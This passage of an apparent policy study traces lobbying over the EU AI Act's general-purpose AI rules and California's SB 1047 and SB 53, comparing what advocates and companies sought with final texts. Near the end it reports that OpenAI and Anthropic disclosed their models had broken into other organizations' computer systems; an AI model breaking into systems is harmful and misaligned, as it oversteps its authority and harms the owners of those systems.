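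These numbers come from a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, and they exclude any meeting that officials didn't register. The Parliament data also end in October 2023. But the imbalance is too large for small errors in the count to explain. The numbers don't measure whether the meetings worked, since a politician can listen to a company and then vote against what it wants.

Parliament adopted its position on June 14, 2023. It no longer treated general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and instead created a category of "foundation models", trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Under a new Article 28b, their providers would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of their copyrighted training data. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes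 the softer approach to the spring lobbying. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, complained that the approach was much narrower than Parliament's earlier work. Dropping the high-risk default moved Parliament away from the Institute's position, but Article 28b moved it closer, because it put duties directly into the law, whereas the Council had left them for later.

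### Requests for the final negotiations

The two institutions and the Commission then had to merge their versions in closed meetings called trilogues. In *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), the Institute asked them to apply the same duties to all general-purpose systems, because a separate class of foundation models might lead companies to change how they sold their products to avoid the rules. It wanted outside auditors to approve a system before its release. It wanted providers to carry out "know-your-customer" checks, which meant finding out how business customers planned to use a model and cutting off those who used it dangerously. It also asked the negotiators to delete the Council's exemption for excluded uses and create an independent EU agency for AI.

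According to the Institute, Microsoft had already proposed a version of the customer checks, and OpenAI favored such measures. On most other points the companies wanted the opposite. Documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government show that Google asked in September for rules covering only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that companies had not put on the market. Both companies, along with Meta, opposed disclosure of copyrighted training material. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set the three official versions beside its own preferred wording. The US government suggested that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

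Companies also had good information. A Microsoft paper dated October 13 argued for covering only the top tier of foundation models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering tiers of rules. An anonymous technology expert said of Microsoft's lobbyists, "They detect everything." The Future Society, a small AI governance nonprofit, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier. The estimate mattered because the main argument against strict rules was that they would crush small European firms.

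### The attempt to exempt foundation models

Mistral AI, a French start-up with 18 employees, launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Its co-founding adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, wrote that the proposed rules effectively banned European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha. After French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation", according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

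At a trilogue meeting that autumn, the three governments reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. ControlAI, an organization concerned about superintelligent AI, campaigned against the exemption in November and December.

Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a compromise on November 28. The text (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) covered "general-purpose AI models" and put extra duties on models with "systemic risk". It defined systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could seriously harm society as a whole, including public health and national security. It presumed that a model was this capable if its training took more than 10^26 operations. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU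 could also qualify because of its reach. Providers could show compliance through codes of practice.

The institutions reached a deal on December 8 after negotiating for 36 hours. The final Act set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of both the November figure and the one California later used in SB 53, so it covers smaller models. Models above the threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk, but a company can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

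Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though the Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The November draft would have required evaluations of every general-purpose model, but the negotiators limited the testing duty to models with systemic risk while making the threshold stricter.

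Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

| Request | Who made it | Final Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover general-purpose AI | Future of Life Institute, ALLAI, digital rights groups | Granted |
| Leave general-purpose AI out | Microsoft, BSA and nine other associations (2022) | Refused |
| Exempt foundation models | France, Germany and Italy (late 2023) | Refused |
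| Same duties for all general-purpose AI | Future of Life Institute | Refused: extra duties for systemic risk |
| Rules only for the most capable models | Google, Microsoft | Partly granted: heaviest duties only |
| Outside audit before release | Future of Life Institute | Refused, but the Commission can evaluate models |
| Customer checks | Future of Life Institute | Refused |
| No escape by excluding high-risk uses | Future of Life Institute | Granted: duties on models apply whatever the use |
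| Independent EU agency | Future of Life Institute | Partly granted: an AI Office inside the Commission |
| No disclosure about copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused: public summary of training content |

The law covered the companies' models, as the Institute wanted and despite the companies' efforts to keep them out, but it omitted the Institute's strongest enforcement proposals. These included compulsory outside audits, which were probably the costliest item on the Institute's list. *Byte by byte*, written before the deal, concluded that lobbying had "largely succeeded" in preventing the needed requirements for foundation models, which looks too pessimistic given the final text.

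### Who changed the text?

The Future of Life Institute (2024) claimed to have "played a central role" in deliberations over how the Act treats AI risks. Politico, a more independent source, profiled the Institute in late 2022. According to News.am's summary, Politico reported that the Institute had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act and had won arguments against Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the center-right parliamentarian Axel Voss, called the team "rather pragmatic" and credited it with legal and technical expertise. Zenner worked on the Act and had no obvious reason to flatter the Institute. But the profile predates Parliament's version and the final deal, and Zenner's praise doesn't show that the Institute changed the text.

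The strongest evidence for the Institute's influence is the French text of May 2022. The Institute had asked since 2021 for the law to cover general-purpose systems, and in March it had specifically named Article 15. France then proposed both, although the Council had been heading toward an exemption six months earlier.

Matching text can be misleading evidence of influence, however. The Institute's May 2022 paper defined general-purpose systems by their ability to perform "generally applicable functions", and listed functions from image and speech recognition to question answering and translation. The French proposal used almost the same words (Council of the European Union, 2022), but the phrase and the list had both appeared in Slovenia's 2021 exemption, so France may not have copied them from the Institute. The term "systemic risk" raises a similar problem. The Institute asked in 2023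 for the Act to cover systemic risks to society, but it cited the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent, so negotiators could have taken the idea from there.

The timing is also less conclusive than it looks. The Institute's paper mentions that France was considering moving the article on general-purpose systems to Article 4a, and the Institute numbered its own proposals to match. It evidently knew what France was considering, which suggests that it had good contacts, but also that France may already have been moving in that direction. The Institute had held a workshop on the subject shortly before the French announcement, but the workshop was for assistants to members of Parliament, who did not write the Council's text. The same paper borrows arguments from ALLAI and notes that Voss had suggested a version of the idea in Parliament.

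France had its own reasons to propose covering general-purpose systems. A standard argument for doing so, which the Institute also used, was that European firms would otherwise bear the cost of making American models comply. This argument appeals to a government whose companies mostly buy models from abroad, but much less to one with a domestic developer like Mistral. By late 2023, France was trying to remove the kind of rule it had proposed. If national interest drove both positions, the Institute's lobbying may have mattered mainly because the Institute pointed out where that interest lay.

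#### ChatGPT and the digital rights groups

The French text came six months before ChatGPT, and Parliament had begun to debate the question by the summer of 2022. Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers recognized the gap and decided to add provisions after ChatGPT's release, but the simple version of that explanation doesn't fit these dates. ChatGPT is a strong explanation for why a technical dispute then became the most contested part of the law.

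Lawmakers would probably have added some rules for these models in 2023 even without the early campaign. The campaign may still have helped, since negotiators already had a definition, draft articles and colleagues who understood the issue. Even if its only effect was a better-drafted clause, that could justify the cost of a three-person office.

Other small groups also deserve credit. The AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and several academics published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI (described in the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*). According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 others signed it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* presented recommendations for the final negotiations, developed with the University of Amsterdam. These groups are mostly not AI safety organizations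 in the sense used here, because they concentrate on discrimination, privacy and corporate power. Their support might have persuaded lawmakers who distrusted warnings about extinction. Because most of them work outside AI safety, the whole result cannot be credited to safety funding.

#### The end of the exemption

ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists "Defeated exemption for foundation models" among its achievements. The exemption failed during the weeks of the campaign, but ControlAI gives no evidence that the campaign changed any official's position. A simpler explanation is that Parliament had voted for rules for foundation models in June, its negotiators had shown that they would walk out over them, and the Act could not pass without Parliament. ControlAI might have strengthened the negotiators' resolve, but showing this would require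 testimony from a negotiator, or a government that softened its position after the publicity and gave that as the reason.

Wang's (2025) undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, instead examines why the rules became weaker. It uses process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step to see which causes fit the evidence at each stage. Wang argues that EU lawmakers resisted the American companies until June 2023 and gave way only when smaller European firms such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha got involved. These firms had better access to their own governments, and officials found their information more credible and their aims closer to Europe's.

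Corporate Europe Observatory disagrees about the first half of 2023. It thinks Big Tech had already weakened Parliament's position by then. It also questions how separate the two groups of companies were. Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt was a major investor in Mistral. Wang's account fits the sequence of events in the Council better, since France and Germany changed their stance as their own developers grew. But it describes the rules for ordinary general-purpose models as mere encouragement to self-regulate, which makes the result sound weaker than it was, because the Act imposes documentation and copyright duties on the models' providers.

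If Wang is right, Mistral, with 18 people, achieved more in a few months than the large American companies had in two years of lobbying. This supports the idea that having a government as an ally matters more in Brussels than size. But Mistral also had €105 million, a former minister and the potential to become a national champion, and a safety nonprofit can't easily match any of these.

Tracing a case can show that a group made a request before the text changed and that the change resembled the request. It can also rule out some explanations, such as the claim that ChatGPT started everything, which the dates contradict. It cannot show what would have happened without the Institute. The most useful additional evidence would come from the French officials who drafted the May 2022 text, including their emails, earlier drafts and recollections of who persuaded them. On the present evidence,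 it seems likely that the Institute helped get general-purpose AI into the law early, but much less certain that the final law would have left it out otherwise.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act left the details of systemic-risk assessment to the Code of Practice. According to Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), drafting began in September 2024 in four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, civil society and universities. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code (Kroet 2025, Euronews). They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, and Markus Anderljung of the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, who had co-written the 2022 forecast of the Act's "Brussels effect".

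This let a few people from the safety field help write the text, whereas people from the field could only propose amendments during the negotiations over the Act. SaferAI also took part, but it is unclear how much it contributed.

Companies and campaigners each complained that the other had too much influence. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and said that members of civil society led the working groups. Meta called the Code's second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper from early 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

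Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the companies had "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the rules on advanced AI. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting, while civil society groups could often respond only with emojis on an online platform. Nemitz and Oueslati similarly complained that the Commission gave a few leading US companies special access in the last weeks of drafting. In June 2025 the two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest in the drafting, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

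Both complaints could be accurate, because independent experts drafted the code while the companies had more chances to talk to them. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that some observers praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. An organization with two or three policy staff has trouble following four groups at once, while a company can assign a different specialist to each. To stand out among so many participants, a small organization also needed either a seat among the drafters or unusually useful technical material.

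The Code was due in May 2025 but appeared on July 10, three weeks before the Act's duties took effect. Companies had meanwhile pressed the Commission to delay enforcement, but it refused at that point, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

The lobbying then moved on to enforcement. The Commission drafted a regulation on how it would evaluate models and run proceedings against companies, and Risto Uuk responded for the Future of Life Institute in April 2026 with *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk had also been the contact for the Institute's proposed amendments in May 2022. A fair estimate of the multiplier would therefore have to include at least four more years of staff time after the French proposal, and the companies' lobbyists also worked through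 those years.

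## Case history: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California gave small safety organizations a more official role than Brussels did. Three outside groups sponsored each of state senator Scott Wiener's two bills on frontier models. Legislative staff published detailed analyses as the bills moved, so it is fairly easy to see when a clause was added or removed. The reasons are harder to establish, especially Governor Gavin Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signing SB 53 exactly a year later.

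### How SB 1047 began

According to the New York Times, Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, got the idea for the bill after attending "A.I. salons" there in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, quotes this account and adds that a former girlfriend of the blogger went to explain AI risk to Wiener, worked out what to say in the car on the way, and heard a few months later that he had taken it to heart. If this story is accurate, one unpaid conversation helped start a national fight over AI law, though a San Francisco politician who went to AI salons would probably have heard the same argument from someone else.

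The sponsors made different contributions. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group with no special focus on catastrophes, contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that academics and others could use to train models. According to the blog, someone apparently made a deal to combine this plan and the safety rules in one bill. Encode Justice, now called Encode, organized young people and recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The blogger is vague about the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's role and only guesses that it provided technical expertise. Most of this account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, so it is a weak basis for judging how much credit each sponsor deserves.

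### What the bill required

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the bill's March 2024 version, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that developers could expect to perform about as well on common tests.

Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability". The term covered any ability that would make it much easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered a model's ability to do the same amount of damage by committing crimes on its own. A developer that ruled out all of these had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

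A developer that could not do so had to protect the model against theft, create a way to shut it down completely, write a safety protocol and test the model after training. It could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out computing power to check any customer buying enough to train a covered model. They would have had to find out who the customer was and what the computing power was for. The Future of Life Institute had earlier sought similar checks in Brussels.

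A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue safety guidance and review companies' certificates. The attorney general could ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. But these remedies were available only after harm had occurred or when a threat to public safety was imminent.

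The Future of Life Institute, which was not a sponsor, told the committee that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework" and asked for audits by the new Division or by accredited outsiders. A later analysis for the California State Assembly proposed amendments that required third-party audits from 2028 and put the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models. The draft amendments thus included an audit requirement that the Institute had failed to get into the EU AI Act. The Institute may not have caused the change, because the Senate committee's staff had also suggested audits.

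### What Anthropic asked for

The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 (Pluribus News, *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*). Opposition grew over the summer. On August 2, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology.

In a letter headed "Support If Amended", Anthropic asked legislators to replace SB 1047's "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Pre-harm enforcement lets the state act against a company whose precautions look inadequate, even if nothing has gone wrong. Under deterrence, a company chooses its own precautions but faces greater liability if its AI model causes harm and those precautions turn out to have been poor.

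In mid-August the Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill with amendments that Pluribus News described as "designed to calm industry critics". The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed enforcement before harm had occurred, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Some powers moved to the state's Government Operations Agency, which could set binding requirements for private auditors. The Board of Frontier Models stayed in the bill.

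Anthropic (2024) still objected to the agency's power over audits, but now thought the bill could "meaningfully improve our ability to prevent serious risks". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the letter.

This is better evidence of influence than most of what the safety groups can offer. Anthropic made specific requests before the bill was changed, and the changes went most of the way toward meeting them. However, other critics were pressing for changes in the same weeks, and Anthropic could offer the public support of a company the bill would regulate, which a nonprofit could not.

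### The votes and the opponents

House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments improved the bill, but wrote to the Assembly's speaker on August 19 that "substantial problems" remained. OpenAI declared its opposition two days later. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued for federal rules instead, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and asked for a veto.

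The blog Astral Codex Ten also lists Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, as opponents. Elon Musk and his company xAI supported the bill, as did SAG-AFTRA and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some opponents claimed that the largest AI companies were behind the bill and wanted to use it against smaller competitors. The blog points out that three of those companies were trying to defeat it.

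Opponents of the bill released a poll whose wording the blogger considered heavily biased. People from the two sides then agreed on fairer wording, and in a poll that used it, Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 percent.

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28. Ghaffary (2024) reported a vote of 41 to 9 that evening, with 41 being the minimum needed to pass a bill in the 80-member house. The blog Astral Codex Ten later gave the result as 49 to 15, probably because Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call. The Senate accepted the final text by 29 to 9, according to the same blog.

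By then the bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis comparing the two bills, developers still needed a safety protocol, a means of shutting the model down and an outside auditor, and they still could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The sponsors had kept most of their bill through both houses of the legislature, despite opposition from most of the largest AI companies.

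### The veto

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He argued that a rule based on a model's cost and computing power could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used systems, such as whether they made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. (The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act regulated systems according to their use.) Finally, he wanted regulation based on "empirical evidence and science".

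Although Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, an exasperated Wiener complained that the governor thought the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He added that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to amend the bill.

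Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 is the best test of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and also applies regardless of how people use a model. Smaller companies are exempt from its heaviest duties, so it does even less about dangerous models from small developers than SB 1047 would have. Trade associations made this criticism in September 2025, and Newsom signed the bill anyway. So his first two objections can't have been decisive, unless he changed his mind. His demand for evidence is a more credible reason, since SB 53 followed a report by experts he had chosen.

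#### Other explanations

Supporters of the bill mostly blamed the veto on money. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action attributed it to the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Astral Codex Ten names the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to the campaign against removing Newsom from office in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. It also mentions the billionaires Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a motive and an old donation. Nobody has produced a message or a witness showing that a donor changed Newsom's decision.

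Another possibility is that he worried about the state's economy. He began the argument in his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor might fear losing them even if their investors had never given him money. Opposition from Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress also made a veto easier to defend within his own party.

These explanations all fit the most striking difference between the two bills, that SB 53 requires much less of companies, and none is clearly better than the others. Under any of them, the practical lesson for a small organization is the same. SB 1047's sponsors had won over both houses without settling the governor's objections, and they lacked the two-thirds of each house (54 votes in the Assembly) needed to override his veto. In the Washington study by Baumgartner and colleagues, opposition from the president's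 administration similarly hurt a campaign more than a lack of money did.

### SB 53 grows, then shrinks

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced a group of expert advisers. The first member he named was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had published an article against SB 1047. The bill's supporters were suspicious, partly because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up. The group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Li led with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

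Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), without waiting for their report. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, alongside Encode and Economic Security California Action. By April, the bill contained only the CalCompute plan and whistleblower protections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The sponsors and their allies argued that AI researchers would be the first to know about a serious danger, but that their contracts might stop them from reporting it. The committee received no timely letters of opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

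The working group published its final report on June 17. The group recommended that developers disclose more about risks and precautions and report serious incidents, and that whistleblower protection cover dangerous but legal conduct. It also favored independent evaluations. It compared AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers had concealed what they knew about lung cancer.

Wiener then greatly expanded the bill with amendments on July 8 that required large developers to publish safety protocols, issue a report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Eight days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual outside audits from 2030, according to its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It also wanted companies to say whether they could shut a model down in an emergency.

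By late August Wiener was negotiating with technology companies' representatives and trying to win over Newsom, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The bill was amended again on September 2 and 5, and it lost the audits that the committee had proposed less than two months earlier. The Assembly passed it by 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 29 to 8 the next day.

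#### What the negotiators took out

In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a list of the cuts and said their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". The table combines that list with the July analysis and the signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | Version of summer 2025 | Signed law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
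| Company revenue that triggers the heaviest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can update the definition of a large developer | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who deal with safety risks |
| Theft of a model | Company must report it | Company must report it only if it causes death or injury |
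| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| False or misleading statements about risk | Banned | Banned, except reasonable statements in good faith |
| City and county rules on catastrophic AI risk | No state override | State law overrides them |

The negotiators also excluded risks from publicly available information, lawful federal government activities, and falls in share value. The signed law also omits the requirement to disclose whether a company can shut a model down.

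Some of these cuts matter more than the size of the fine. Contractors include the outside specialists who try to make a model misbehave before its release and may see dangers the company would prefer to keep quiet. The new law's extra protections cover only staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

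SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, only once someone has died or been injured as a result. This is odd, because whoever steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the state would want to know about that immediately.

However, the signed law lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that would make an incident a catastrophe, from more than 100 in the July version to more than 50.

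The trade associations did not get everything they asked for. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. The signed law has no such grace period and keeps the fine.

### What the signed law requires

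A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The company sets its own standards on each subject.

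The law then turns those standards from voluntary promises into legal duties. A company must comply with its framework, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. The weakness is that a company can lower its standards without official approval, though it must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

Most other duties concern information:

- When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part.
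- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.
- Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
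- A large developer must give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them every month on its investigation.

Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each publish yearly summaries of the reports they receive, without naming the companies.

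The law departs from the working group's advice in two places. The experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's characteristics, because a small company can build a risky model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Legislators used a revenue threshold anyway, to avoid burdening start-ups. They also dropped the audits, which the Assembly committee thought were in line with the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. Newsom's working group set the direction of the law, but companies' objections and concern for start-ups decided much of the detail.

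### How much of SB 1047 survived?

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations, plus $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations | Survived |
| Safety plan | Required | Required and public | Survived |
| CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster | Plan, once the state funds it | Survived |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees who deal with safety risks | Narrower |
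| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Lost |
| Means of shutting a model down | Required | Not required | Lost |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required | Lost |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Required | Not required | Lost |
| Special state board | Yes | No | Lost |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training; 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation | Lower |
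| Public report on each new model | No | Yes | New |
| Regular summaries of internal-use risks | No | Yes, confidential | New |

On an optimistic reading, the defeat of SB 1047 helped SB 53 become law. Newsom promised in his veto message to work with the legislature on a replacement, and the working group's recommendations led to one he could sign. It probably helped that one of the group's leaders had criticized the first bill. The final Assembly vote was 49 to 15 on SB 1047 and 59 to 7 on SB 53. The sponsors also had a bill already moving through the legislature when the group reported, which allowed Wiener to turn its recommendations into law within four months.

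A pessimist can reply that SB 53 passed because it no longer contained much that companies feared. Unlike SB 1047, it can't stop a company from releasing a model. Its penalties are also smaller. Under SB 1047, a first penalty could have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. That would have been roughly $10 million for the cheapest model covered, if computing made up nearly all of its training cost, and $100 million for a model that used $1 billion of computing. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, however expensive the model.

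SB 53 is a weaker deterrent to disaster than SB 1047 would have been, but somewhat better at making companies disclose what they are doing. SB 1047's large penalties would have applied only when a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for failing to publish a required document or report an incident on time. Whether disclosure makes anyone safer depends on what readers, journalists and officials do with the information.

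Wiener and the sponsors gained a good deal from SB 53 compared with the realistic alternatives in 2025, which were a bill about whistleblowers and computing, like the one in April, or no law at all. SB 53 looks like a retreat from SB 1047, but Newsom had already shown that he would not sign SB 1047.

The sponsors' share of the credit for this gain is less certain. They helped bring the issue before Newsom in 2024, and he wrote that SB 1047 "magnified the conversation" about AI threats. Without that bill, the working group would probably not have existed in the same form. But the large expansion of SB 53 came after the governor's experts reported, so some of the credit belongs to those experts, whom the sponsors did not choose. The EU's Code of Practice, which appeared two days after Wiener's July amendments, may also have helped. It called for similar safety documents from many of the same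 companies, which made California's version easier for them to accept.

Legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use of safety frameworks as an industry practice, although not all of them reported consistently. In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office had similarly described SB 1047, the tougher bill, as codifying commitments the largest companies had already made. This was a good argument for getting votes, but it adds to the doubt about how much SB 53 changed, which only the companies' compliance records can settle.

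### Where the companies stood

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified support | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not on the Assembly committee's September list |
| Meta | Opposed | Not on the list |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Not on the list |

OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz are not on the list of organizations that had registered a position on SB 53, but they may not have been neutral, because companies can also object through trade associations. Five organizations, including the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and four more opposed it unless legislators amended it.

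The list of supporters has more than 50 entries, from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to a district council of iron workers. There are fewer distinct supporters than entries, because Encode appears three times under slightly different names.

Anthropic was the only large AI developer on the list. It praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill and told legislators that the law would formalize what it and several rivals already did. It warned that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Safety organizations make the same argument for binding rules, and Anthropic may well have been sincere. It also already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so it would have had less to change than a competitor that published neither. Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and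 Baptists would predict this kind of alliance, and a law no stricter than the company could comfortably accept.

### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By the time California finished SB 53, both houses of New York's legislature had already passed a bill of their own, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state assembly, wrote the bill, and Hinton and Bengio backed it, as they had backed SB 1047.

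The California and New York bills both required a safety framework, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and they defined the main risks in similar ways. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found several differences in September 2025. New York's bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and it protected contractors. Its penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Only California's bill required a public report on each new model and had a procedure for reviewing its definitions.

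Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Bores, who was running for Congress, became a target of the industry's election spending.

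The sponsors of SB 53 can claim that their law spread, since New York adopted much of the same framework. But the copying also lowered New York's penalties. Under the bill New York's legislators had passed, a company could have been fined $10 million. The maximum for a first violation is now $1 million, the same amount California's negotiators had settled on three months earlier.

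## Compliance records: what AI companies did once the rules applied

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. The leading developers have mostly kept publishing the same kinds of safety documents as before. The main additions are reports to officials, most of which the public can't read. No fine under either law was publicly known by early December 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in summer 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems.

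### Voluntary practice and new duties

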